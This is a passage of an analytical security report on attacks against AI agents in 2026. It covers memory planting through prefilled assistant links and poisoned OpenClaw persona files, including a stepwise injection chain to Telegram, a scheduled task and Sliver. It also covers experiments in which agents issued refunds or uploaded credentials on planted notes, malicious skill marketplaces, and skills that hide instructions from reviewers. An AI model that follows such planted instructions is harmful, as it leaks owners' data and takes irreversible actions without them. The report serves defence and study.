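Unit 42 described the problem as a general weakness of language models rather than a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that customers could easily reduce the risk by enabling Bedrock Guardrails, its filtering feature, with the policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, so its demonstration doesn't test that claim. Unit 42 also gave no success rate. The demonstration shows only that the attack could work on a chatbot with default prompts and little protection.

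### Recommendations planted through links

The first good evidence of people outside research trying to plant memories in assistants came from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links to influence what assistants remembered. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, as the user expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

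The text arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted may not apply. Users can see the prompt by checking the link's full address before clicking, but few would think to do so.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. (The post's summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising for assistants to store. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package called CiteMET, whose promoters advertised such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

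These figures show that dozens of companies tried the technique on people who had not agreed to it, but not how common it was. Microsoft counted distinct prompts, and a single prompt could appear in one email or in a million. Microsoft also doesn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the text. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its account of an executive who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical.

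A saved entry would not prove that the attempt had worked either, because the assistant might ignore it or might have recommended the company anyway. The effect is the difference between two rates:

Effect = P(recommends the company, with the entry) − P(recommends the company, without it)

Estimating a memory entry's effect on an assistant's answers requires asking the same questions many times with and without the entry. Microsoft reported no such comparison. Later in 2026, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues) and *MemoryDojo* studied under controlled conditions how poisoned memories affect later sessions.

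## Altered persona files in personal agents, 2026

Altering an agent's identity files is a more reliable attack than planting memories, because the agent's software loads those files at every session. In early 2026, security researchers showed that a document from a stranger could lead to changes in OpenClaw's persona file, and an academic team measured how often four language models acted on poisoned files. By May, criminals were distributing malware that tampered with coding assistants' instruction files.

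### Why attackers want an editable identity file

OpenClaw's agent can edit its own identity files, so prompt injection may be enough to change them, and the new text has the authority of the system prompt. It can also affect more of the agent's work than a typical memory does, because a rule in SOUL.md can apply to any request, while a false note about invoices matters when the owner asks about invoices. Another file, HEARTBEAT.md, can make the agent act when the owner has asked for nothing. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, it lists periodic tasks that the agent carries out in its main session. TOOLS.md holds technical details of the owner's environment, such as the remote computers she logs in to.

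### From a document to a changed persona

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, published in February 2026, describes a demonstration on a Windows computer. In the scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw with a model such as GPT-5.2 and connects it to her company's Slack and Google Workspace accounts. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. The attacker writes a document with ordinary business text at the top and a prompt injection further down. The agent reads it while carrying out a task for the employee.
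2. The injected text leads the agent to add a new communication channel, a Telegram bot that the attacker has set up. OpenClaw now accepts the attacker's messages as instructions.
3. Through the bot, the attacker tells the agent to create a scheduled task in Windows. Every two minutes the task rewrites SOUL.md, adding an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's server.
4. The attacker has the agent download and run Sliver, a program for controlling computers remotely. After that he no longer needs the agent.

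The researchers also used the Telegram channel to find files on the computer, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals. None of this required a software flaw, because OpenClaw lets its agent add channels, edit its own files and run commands.

Zenity Labs withheld the injected text and gave no success rate. Its demonstration shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often a model would follow the injected instructions.

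### Cleaning up after the attack

If the employee notices the unfamiliar Telegram bot and removes it, the attacker loses that channel, but the scheduled task keeps rewriting SOUL.md and the agent keeps fetching his orders. If she restores a clean SOUL.md instead, the task overwrites it within two minutes. If she deletes only the task, the altered SOUL.md can still direct the agent to the attacker's server, where he can leave an order to recreate the task.

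She therefore has to stop the agent, then remove every foothold before restarting it. Reinstalling OpenClaw or replacing its workspace would not remove the scheduled task, which is stored in Windows. If Sliver has run, the attacker could have hidden other programs anywhere on the machine, so it is safer to rebuild the machine and replace every password and key the agent could reach.

She also needs a copy of SOUL.md from before the agent read the document. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide* mentions one user who copies his whole workspace to GitHub every night. The same habit would give her earlier versions to choose from.

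Investigators can also find evidence in OpenClaw's own records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* explains that the main settings file lists the agents on an installation. Session records can include a snapshot of the available skills, with the location of each skill's instruction file and the text about skills that the model received. The snapshot can reveal a skill that someone has since deleted.

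Checking SOUL.md on disk doesn't always reveal which persona the model received. OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, once included a novelty feature, which the owner had to switch on, that replaced the persona in memory with the contents of another file, SOUL_EVIL.md. Clawdbot's *SOUL Evil Hook* explains that the swap happened at random or during a set period each day and left the files on disk unchanged. An attacker who could change the settings and add a file might also have used the feature, and a checksum of SOUL.md would still have matched. OpenClaw later removed the feature and listed the removal among its security fixes. Investigators can avoid this blind spot by recording the full text that the software sends to the model.

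### Attacks on a live installation

Wang and colleagues measured success rates in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, released in April 2026 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and local files. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved, and the researchers controlled every address that received email.

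The researchers designed 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan, a psychiatric evaluation or customers' payment records. The other six were actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding all recent charges, cancelling every subscription, ending a contract by email or deleting the agent's own workspace.

The tests covered 88 cases per model, each run five times. Twelve cases had no poisoning and served as a baseline, while 24 poisoned the agent's knowledge, 26 its identity files and 26 its skills. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Any refusal, question or delay counted as a successful defence.

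The researchers planted the text in one session and triggered the harmful action in another. In one case, they had the agent record in MEMORY.md that its owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. When later asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without asking. In another case, they added a false backup address to USER.md, and the agent uploaded passwords and keys there when asked to back up its settings. It still recognised the data as sensitive, but treated the destination as approved by the owner. Wang and colleagues point out that an owner could check a claim about past refunds against payment records, but would have no outside record for checking a claim about whom she trusts.

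The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, in per cent.

| What the attacker poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Knowledge | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 | 74.4 |
| Identity files | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 | 64.3 |
| Skills | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 | 68.3 |

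Half of the 24 cases in the knowledge row don't involve persistent state, because the misleading text was only in the current conversation and the attack was planted and triggered in the same session. The identity row covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the persona itself.

### Planting and triggering

An agent can resist by refusing to store the planted text or by refusing to act on it later, and Wang and colleagues measured these separately. The first number in each cell is the percentage of attempts in which the agent stored the text. The second is the percentage in which it took the harmful action once the text was in place.

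| What the attacker changed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | 75.0 / 80.0 | 100 / 85.0 | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 |
| Identity files | 65.4 / 60.8 | 96.2 / 76.2 | 85.4 / 91.5 | 89.2 / 93.1 |
| Current conversation | 100 / 40.0 | 100 / 83.3 | 100 / 76.7 | 100 / 80.0 |
| Written part of a skill | 100 / 3.3 | 100 / 35.0 | 100 / 40.0 | 100 / 75.0 |
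| Script in a skill | 100 / 100 | 100 / 77.1 | 100 / 98.6 | 100 / 100 |

The planting rate is 100% by definition for skills, because the test assumed that the user had installed them, and for the current conversation, where nothing had to be saved. Only the other planting rates measure the models' behaviour. Every model except Opus 4.6 almost always accepted a change to MEMORY.md. All the models accepted changes to their identity files less often, especially to AGENTS.md, which holds their rules of behaviour.

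Opus 4.6 acted on misleading text 40% of the time when the text was in the current conversation and 80% of the time when it was in MEMORY.md. This fits the idea that storing text gives it more authority, though the two sets of cases also used different wording.

Multiplying the two rates doesn't always give the success rate of the full attack. For GPT-5.4 and identity files,

0.962 × 0.762 ≈ 73%

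but the full attack succeeded only 63.1% of the time. The researchers measured triggering in separate runs, with the hostile text already in the files. In a full attack the agent wrote the entry, and may have worded it less usefully for the attacker.

The planting rates probably overstate what an outsider could achieve. The test system sent its prompts through Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses. The prompts asked the agent directly to change its files. An outsider's text in an email or on a web page would first have to pass for a request from the owner. Zenity Labs' attack began with that harder step, but Wang and colleagues' results don't show how often it would succeed.

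### Warnings and checklists

Wang and colleagues tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates under poisoning. The first added facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third was a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist the agent goes through before any action with serious consequences. Among other things, the agent checks whether the owner clearly requested the action or whether it is inferring the request from a habit or a stored note.

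The percentages below are again the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge poisoned | Identity files poisoned | Skills poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| Checklist loaded at the start | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

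Loading the security skill's checklist at the start of each session made a large difference. When the researchers only installed the skill, the agent didn't open it on its own, even before sensitive operations named in its description. An owner who installs a security skill and assumes it is working may have little protection.

The checklist was much less effective against poisoned skills because a script runs without the model reading it. Scripts made up 14 of the 26 skill cases, or 54%, so an attack success rate of 63.8% is about what to expect if nearly all the scripts still worked.

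The checklist's results against poisoned text may be somewhat inflated. It warns about soft descriptions such as "the usual", and the request that triggered the false refund habit used that phrase, so the checklist might do less well against attacks with different wording. The scoring also favours any defence that makes the agent ask more questions, and the researchers did not report how often the checklist interrupted legitimate tasks.

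### What file protection blocked

The researchers then tried to protect the files themselves by adding an instruction to AGENTS.md for the agent to show the owner any change that could affect its future behaviour and wait for approval before writing it. They tested this with the attack prompts for memory and identity files and with a matching set of harmless requests, such as recording a contact's details or a refund policy. The table gives the percentage of changes the agent made.

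| Requested change | Protection | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Off | 68.4 | 97.4 | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Malicious | On | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Legitimate | Off | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Legitimate | On | 10.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.2 |

On average, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. Legitimate updates fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. (The abstract's figure of 97% for blocked injections seems to come from GPT-5.4 alone. The fall in the average is a reduction of 94%.)

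Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to learn fundamentally trades off against its safety, because the models could not tell legitimate changes from harmful ones. The models did hold back almost every change in the test, but the researchers had instructed them to hold back any lasting change until the owner approved it. An agent that proposed a legitimate update and waited was therefore following instructions, yet the test counted the update as blocked, even though an owner might have approved it.

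File protection may therefore demand more of the owner's attention than it takes away from the agent's ability to learn. How much attention it demands depends on how often an agent proposes changes to its files and how carefully people read the proposals. A study with real users could measure both. An owner who gets a dozen requests a day may start approving them without reading, and would then approve a false backup address along with the rest.

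The protection was also only an instruction to the model. Nothing in the software enforced the wait, and Sonnet 4.5 still made about one in six of the malicious changes.

### How far the weakness is structural

Wang and colleagues argue that the vulnerability comes from the agent's architecture rather than any particular model. They note that poisoning raised the attack success rate for every model and every type of state. The rate more than tripled even for Opus 4.6, the most resistant model.

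The evidence for this is strong for scripts. Opus 4.6 almost never followed hostile instructions in a skill's text, but it ran the harmful script every time. A more cautious model can help only if it reads the script before running it, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did.

For text, the rate of harm varied widely by model. All four models ran on the same OpenClaw installation, yet poisoned identity files led to harm in 85.4% of cases with Sonnet 4.5 and 33.1% with Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro did harm about as often without any poisoning (36.7%) as Opus 4.6 did with poisoned identity files. The rate for Opus 4.6 tripled partly because it started low. It rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 59 for Sonnet 4.5.

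OpenClaw's design seems to create the opportunity for attack by loading editable text as trusted instructions, and the model seems to largely determine how often an attacker can exploit it. Zenity Labs asserted that changing the model would not materially affect its attack, but reported no comparison between models. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the difference could be large.

The percentages may not apply to other attacks or platforms. Security researchers with experience of attacking OpenClaw wrote all the cases by hand, and the five runs measure only how much a model's results vary on those cases. Each of the 12 baseline cases accounts for more than eight percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one platform, and suggest that their results are probably a lower bound because an attacker could poison several parts of the agent at once. However,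 the tests used direct requests to plant the changes, so the results may overstate the success of an attacker who can only send an email.

### Shared persona packages

Owners can also install a persona that somebody else wrote. An attacker who publishes a malicious one doesn't need prompt injection, because the owner adds the text to the trusted files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that a compromised collection of templates could pass hidden instructions to every agent that uses one. This is a proposed threat, with little evidence of real attacks.

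The best-known example comes from ClawSouls, which runs a persona marketplace and offers a scanner for personas. The company's *Your Agent's Identity File Is a Security Surface* describes a trading persona that told the agent to update CLAUDE.md, an instruction file for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, with new strategy settings. The changes would remain in the file after the session and might survive even if the user deleted the persona. ClawSouls called the package "Not malicious".

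In another post, ClawSouls calls what seems to be the same discovery a real-world attack, and says the persona contained instructions for the agent to make changes without the user's awareness. The posts also differ on whether the package was on ClawSouls' marketplace or on GitHub. Since the company has an interest in promoting its scanner, the safer conclusion is that someone published a persona that edited other instruction files. There is no evidence that it harmed anyone.

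The scanner, SoulScan, checks packages against 55 patterns, including commands to ignore earlier instructions, encoded text and requests to hide something from the user. It also compares files, for example to see whether SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md give the agent the same name. ClawSouls allows only text, data and image files in packages, which excludes scripts, and limits each file to 100 KB. The company acknowledges that pattern matching misses more sophisticated injections, and it doesn't report how often the scanner misses attacks or raises false alarms.

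Scanner rules against self-modification are particularly hard to write. OpenClaw's default rules include an instruction for the agent to update its profile of the owner, so a scanner that flagged every such instruction would also flag the default template. A scanner that looked only for familiar wording would miss paraphrases.

Tools for sharing personas can also introduce risks. ClawHub's *OpenSoul* is an automated review of a persona-sharing skill on OpenClaw's public skill registry. It warned that the skill used a persona's identifier directly in a file path, so a malicious identifier could make the skill overwrite the user's instruction files. The review also found that the skill automatically removed only private details that matched certain patterns, so owners who shared their personas might publish more than they intended. The review did not report that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

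### TrapDoor

Criminals targeted assistants' instruction files in TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket reported in May 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers published more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the main public registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust software. The earliest activity dates from 22 May, and a group of accounts then released packages in quick succession.

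The packages targeted developers working on cryptocurrency and AI, and stole login keys, cloud credentials, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Several of the npm packages shared a program that searched for credentials and tested whether those for Amazon's cloud service and GitHub were valid.

In this campaign, attackers also tampered with CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, a similar file for the coding assistant Cursor. Malware running on a developer's computer can steal her files directly, but the altered instructions can remain after she removes the package. If she saves the altered file to a shared code repository, her colleagues' assistants may load it too, even if her colleagues never installed the malware. A reviewer might mistake the change for a routine documentation edit.

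The security company SOCRadar notes that public reports include no definitive list of victims or figure for losses. The published figures also don't show how many assistants followed the planted instructions. TrapDoor is therefore good evidence that attackers consider these files worth changing, but it doesn't provide a real-world success rate to compare with Wang and colleagues' results.

SOCRadar advises developers to look for packages they added or updated around 22–25 May, and to check their repositories and home directories for unexpected changes to CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules. Copies in a home directory need particular care because they may be outside any repository and so have no change history to compare them with.

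## Malware packaged as agent skills, and how it is detected

The TrapDoor attackers used ordinary software packages to change assistants' instruction files. An attacker can also use a malicious skill, which delivers hostile instructions and code together in a package that the owner installs for her agent. In early 2026, criminals published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. ClawHub now scans every skill, but published tests of skill scanners report widely different accuracy, and a skill can change after it passes.

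### Why a skill is hard to judge

Understanding an ordinary program's code is enough to know what the program can do, but a skill's effects also depend on how a model interprets its instructions. For example, a script that uploads a folder is useful if the skill's instructions direct it to the owner's backup account, but it steals data if they name a stranger's account. A tool that examines only the script can't distinguish the two cases, because the code is the same. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) cites a study of skills that leak credentials, in which 76.3% of cases required analyzing the description and the program logic together.

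The harmful code may also be missing from the package. The setup instructions can include downloading a program from a server, and whoever controls that server decides what it delivers. A scan of the package shows only the download step, which many legitimate skills also need.

Models sometimes refuse hostile instructions, but they cannot refuse a script that runs without their reading it, as the OpenClaw experiment by Wang and colleagues showed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign that had four ways of starting its malware: instructing the agent to run it, or running it when someone installed a package, loaded a library or its command-line tool, or used a routine function of the installed program. In the last three cases, the model only had to approve a step that looked normal.

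Once running, the malware can do whatever the agent can. Unit 42 points out that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

### The ClawHub campaign

At the end of January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on the ClawHub marketplace, according to The Hacker News. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills there with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi identified 341 malicious skills (11.9%), of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

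The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation whose prerequisites section told users to install another program first. Windows users had to download and open a password-protected archive containing a keylogger. The password kept antivirus scanners from inspecting the contents. Mac users had to paste a script into Terminal. The script installed malware that Koi identified as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals had also spread through shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations.

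Koi counted 111 disguises as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, 51 as finance or social media tools, and 34 as trading bots for Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 posed as automatic updaters. A smaller group offered to connect the agent to Google Workspace, which would have given the attackers a path to the owner's email and documents. (Koi's categories add up to slightly more than 335, so the individual counts are approximate.)

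The remaining six skills used other methods. Two were Polymarket search tools with hundreds of lines of working code that hid a backdoor, which connected to the attacker whenever someone ran a search. Three asked the user to install a fake authentication tool. The last posed as a weather tool and sent out a file containing the agent's credentials. In total, 338 of the 341 skills relied on someone installing a program from outside the package, so a malware scan of the skills' own files could have missed them.

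A person reading those files had a better chance of spotting the malware. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) notes that many of the hostile instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md, a skill's main instruction file. OpenSourceMalware, a community that tracks malicious packages, found no evidence that anyone was scanning the marketplace.

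### Why the counts differ

OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills. Neither group reconciled the two counts, but their different methods probably explain much of the gap. Koi audited the whole marketplace once. OpenSourceMalware published its report on 1 February and revised it over the next two days as attackers uploaded more skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (2026).

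The groups also selected skills differently. OpenSourceMalware's total counts the skills of seven publisher accounts, including at least one skill that its own table marks as not malicious. It followed attackers who shared a single server, whereas Koi's total includes skills that sent data elsewhere. The two lists overlap heavily, so adding the totals would count many skills twice. The groups also disagreed about the Mac malware, which OpenSourceMalware thought was probably a new strain of a different program, NovaStealer.

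Both totals also overstate the number of separate attacks. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386 skills OpenSourceMalware counted, including 28 copies of the same automatic updater under slightly different names. People downloaded that account's skills almost 7,000 times, but nobody knows how many then ran the malware.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 (7.7%), including fake security scanners. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in a sample of 3,984 skills and found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of them. A critical issue can be an honest developer's mistake, so the 13.4% isn't comparable with Koi's 7.7%. The problem has continued since. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a further count by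 the security company Acronis in November.

### How marketplaces screen skills

ClawHub first let users report suspicious skills, and hid any skill that more than three people had reported. In February it began scanning with Google's VirusTotal service. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process:

1. ClawHub computes a hash of the skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's database.
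2. If the hash is new, ClawHub uploads the skill to Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool in which a language model analyses the whole package.
3. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
4. It scans every active skill again each day.

The hash lookup matches only exact copies. An optional VirusTotal add-on that works inside agents has the same limit, because its strictest setting blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged (VirusTotal, June 2026).

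According to VirusTotal (2026), Code Insight can assess new skills using a Gemini model, which starts with SKILL.md, reads the scripts and other files it refers to, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of its description. The model checks for downloads of outside code, access to sensitive data, and instructions that could lead the agent to behave unsafely. This approach suits prose instructions better than a list of virus signatures does, but OpenClaw's developers still called the scanning "not a silver bullet" because a carefully written prompt injection could get through.

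Reputation is a weak check in such a young marketplace. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who later joined the OpenClaw project, published a demonstration skill with a backdoor and artificially inflated its popularity, and many users then downloaded it. In June 2026, a security company called AIR tried something similar with a harmless fake skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that it passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. By AIR's own figures, the skill reached 26,000 agents.

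Some services also run skills in a sandbox. In August, Zenity (2026) introduced one such service, AI Total, which it says it used to find dozens of malicious skills that static analysis had missed.

### Hostile skills with no malicious code

The ClawHavoc skills led people to conventional malware. In October 2026, VirusTotal reported on attacks that often need no malware. It had analysed 35,878 skills and classed 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious, and 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) summarises these results, which come from part III of its series "From Automation to Infection". People had submitted the skills to VirusTotal, so 18.5% doesn't estimate the share of malicious skills on any marketplace.

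One of the skills, for writing sales emails, contained an instruction to send a copy of every message, along with a research spreadsheet, to an outside address. Another, for looking up World Health Organization statistics, contained an instruction to always report zero for malaria in Nigeria. Neither instruction involves unusual code or a stolen password. A scanner can identify the copied emails as a leak only if it can infer that the owner would not want them sent to that address.

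Authors hid the instruction in only 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%). In 56, it came after 78 to 825 blank lines, so a reader might assume the file had ended and a scanner that shortens long files might never reach it. In 28, it was in an HTML comment, which GitHub and marketplace pages don't display but an agent reads. Six used invisible Unicode characters, either to spell out the instruction or to break up the phrases a scanner looks for. These are minimum figures, because VirusTotal counted a skill only if the hidden part was the instruction it had flagged.

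One skill was presented as a tool for finding invisible characters in an agent's memory files, but it used such characters to hide its own instruction. The hidden text told the agent to save a rule to persistent memory and add a slogan to every reply. The file ended with a note telling automated reviewers that the skill was safe and asking them to approve it. If a model-based scanner had followed this note, the prompt injection would have succeeded.

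VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file instead of the displayed page, and removing invisible characters and long blank stretches before any scan. These steps take little effort and should defeat most of the hiding techniques above, but a scanner would still have to recognise the instruction as harmful.

### How accurate the scanners are

Truong-Le and colleagues compared their own detection system with four scanner configurations on 80 malicious and 60 clean skills that they had set aside during development. Three of the configurations use fixed patterns, and the fourth adds a small language model to Cisco's scanner. The researchers' system combines pattern matching, a sandbox run and a group of language models that weigh the evidence.

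| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Clean skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft) | 33% | 28% |
| YARA rules | 91% | 82% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 85% | 8% |

The YARA rules, a public collection of malware patterns, raised an average of 106 alerts per clean skill and 60 per malicious one. Legitimate skills often download software, read access keys and contact outside services, so counting suspicious operations does little to identify malicious skills.

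To see which evidence helped, the researchers gave the same language models different material:

| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught | Clean skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 68% | 35% |
| Contents and pattern matches | 35% | 5% |
| Contents and sandbox results | 79% | 8% |
| All three | 85% | 8% |

The sandbox results made the largest difference. For each skill, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 tried the instructions for up to five minutes in an isolated container. The researchers told it to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped, so the system could detect a request to send passwords to a stranger without sending them. But the agent chose which permitted actions to try, and each skill had only one saved run, so the researchers warn that a run without malicious actions doesn't prove a skill is clean.

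Their comparison with Cisco's scanner is less informative, because their system used a language model with 122 billion parameters for its main decisions and Cisco's used one with 8 billion. The 8% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It comes from 5 of 60 skills, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Most of the skills counted as clean in the full collection came from a public list that the researchers had not checked for malware, so some of the apparent false alarms could have been correct.

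Other tests of the same scanners gave very different results. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local configuration of Cisco's scanner caught only 6.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of clean ones. Much of the difference from the 91% above is probably due to the rule for declaring a skill malicious, since Truong-Le and colleagues required only a single alert. *MaliciousSkillBench* also tried other thresholds, but they reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, and none worked well.

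A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on the clean skills used to test it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduced SkillFortify, a scanner that caught 250 of 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and raised no false alarms on 270 clean ones. Its developers cautioned that they had generated the clean skills to contain no malicious behaviour, and that real skills, which routinely run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test. In one *MaliciousSkillBench* test, SkillFortify did little better than guessing, catching 57% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagging 49% of the clean ones.

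Scanners seem to detect malicious skills better when they use a stronger language model. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) tested one scanner with different models on 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 real skills. With the strongest models, the scanner caught nearly every malicious skill, but the false-alarm rate varied considerably between models. The same project developed both the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test would be better evidence.

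### What an alarm means at different base rates

In the earlier base-rate example, a detector caught 99% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones, yet only about 9% of its alarms were right, because one file in 10,000 was malicious. The result is very different for a marketplace like ClawHub at the time of Koi's audit. If 12% of 10,000 skills are malicious, the same detector gives

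True alarms: 1,200 × 0.99 = 1,188

False alarms: 8,800 × 0.001 ≈ 9

Share of alarms that are right: 1,188 / (1,188 + 9) ≈ 99.3%

A marketplace could reasonably block everything this detector flagged. But none of the scanners that Truong-Le and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate near 0.1%, and 12% may be far too high for other marketplaces. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed just over 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300. The table uses the measured error rates to calculate the share of alarms that would be correct in each case.

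| Detector | 12% of skills malicious | 1 in 300 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Detector from the earlier example | 99% | 77% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 58% | 3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, any alert | 18% | 0.6% |

In the researchers' own test, 93% of the skills their system flagged were malicious, but more than half of all the skills tested were malicious. At ESET's rate of malicious skills, a marketplace using the system would have to review about 30 flagged skills to find one that was malicious. It could still use the flags to decide which skills deserve a slower check.

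Successful screening also makes alarms about the remaining skills less reliable. As a marketplace removes the crude copies, malicious skills become a smaller share of what is left, and these are the hardest for scanners to recognise.

### What a scan misses when a skill changes later

The July 2026 campaign shows how an attacker can first build a following with a clean skill. On 2 July an account calling itself Karli copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published the copy under an almost identical name. By 5 July the copy's skills were on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. They were unchanged copies of the genuine skills, so they contained no malware for a scanner to find that day.

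On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred agents to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing. That day the leading skill ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

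Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, when their counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller, because the counters don't track unique people and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. Karli had also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed malicious for three weeks.

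Software is updated routinely, so a marketplace can't treat every change as suspicious. ESET found that 28% of the skills in an early set of more than 60,000 scans were updates to existing ones. In its example, a skill lets an agent spend money from a credit card, and its author could later redirect the purchases to himself. ClawHub's daily scans can detect such an edit, but up to a day late and only if the scanner recognises the new version as harmful. To avoid the delay in detection, a marketplace could approve one exact version, identified by its hash, and hold back any other version until it has passed a scan.

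This doesn't help if the skill downloads its harmful part. The attacker can replace the program on the server while the skill's files and hash stay the same, so another static scan will find nothing new. Running the skill again in a sandbox might reveal the change, but the server could send a harmless program to any computer that looks like a scanner's. It is safer to require that a skill include everything it runs, or to block downloads from servers the owner has not approved.

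An installed skill can also change without its publisher's involvement. Truong-Le and colleagues describe research in which hostile instructions led an agent to insert new logic into a harmless skill on the owner's machine. The proposed defence was to make the skill files read-only so that the agent could not edit them.

Removing a skill from the marketplace doesn't remove the copies people have installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users of the cloned skills had to delete them by hand. Some skills in VirusTotal's study also contained instructions for agents to write entries into MEMORY.md, SOUL.md or AGENTS.md. These entries can keep influencing an agent after its owner has deleted the skill. VirusTotal couldn't say how many skills did this, because legitimate skills also refer to those files.

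## Measurements of how planted memories persist, 2026

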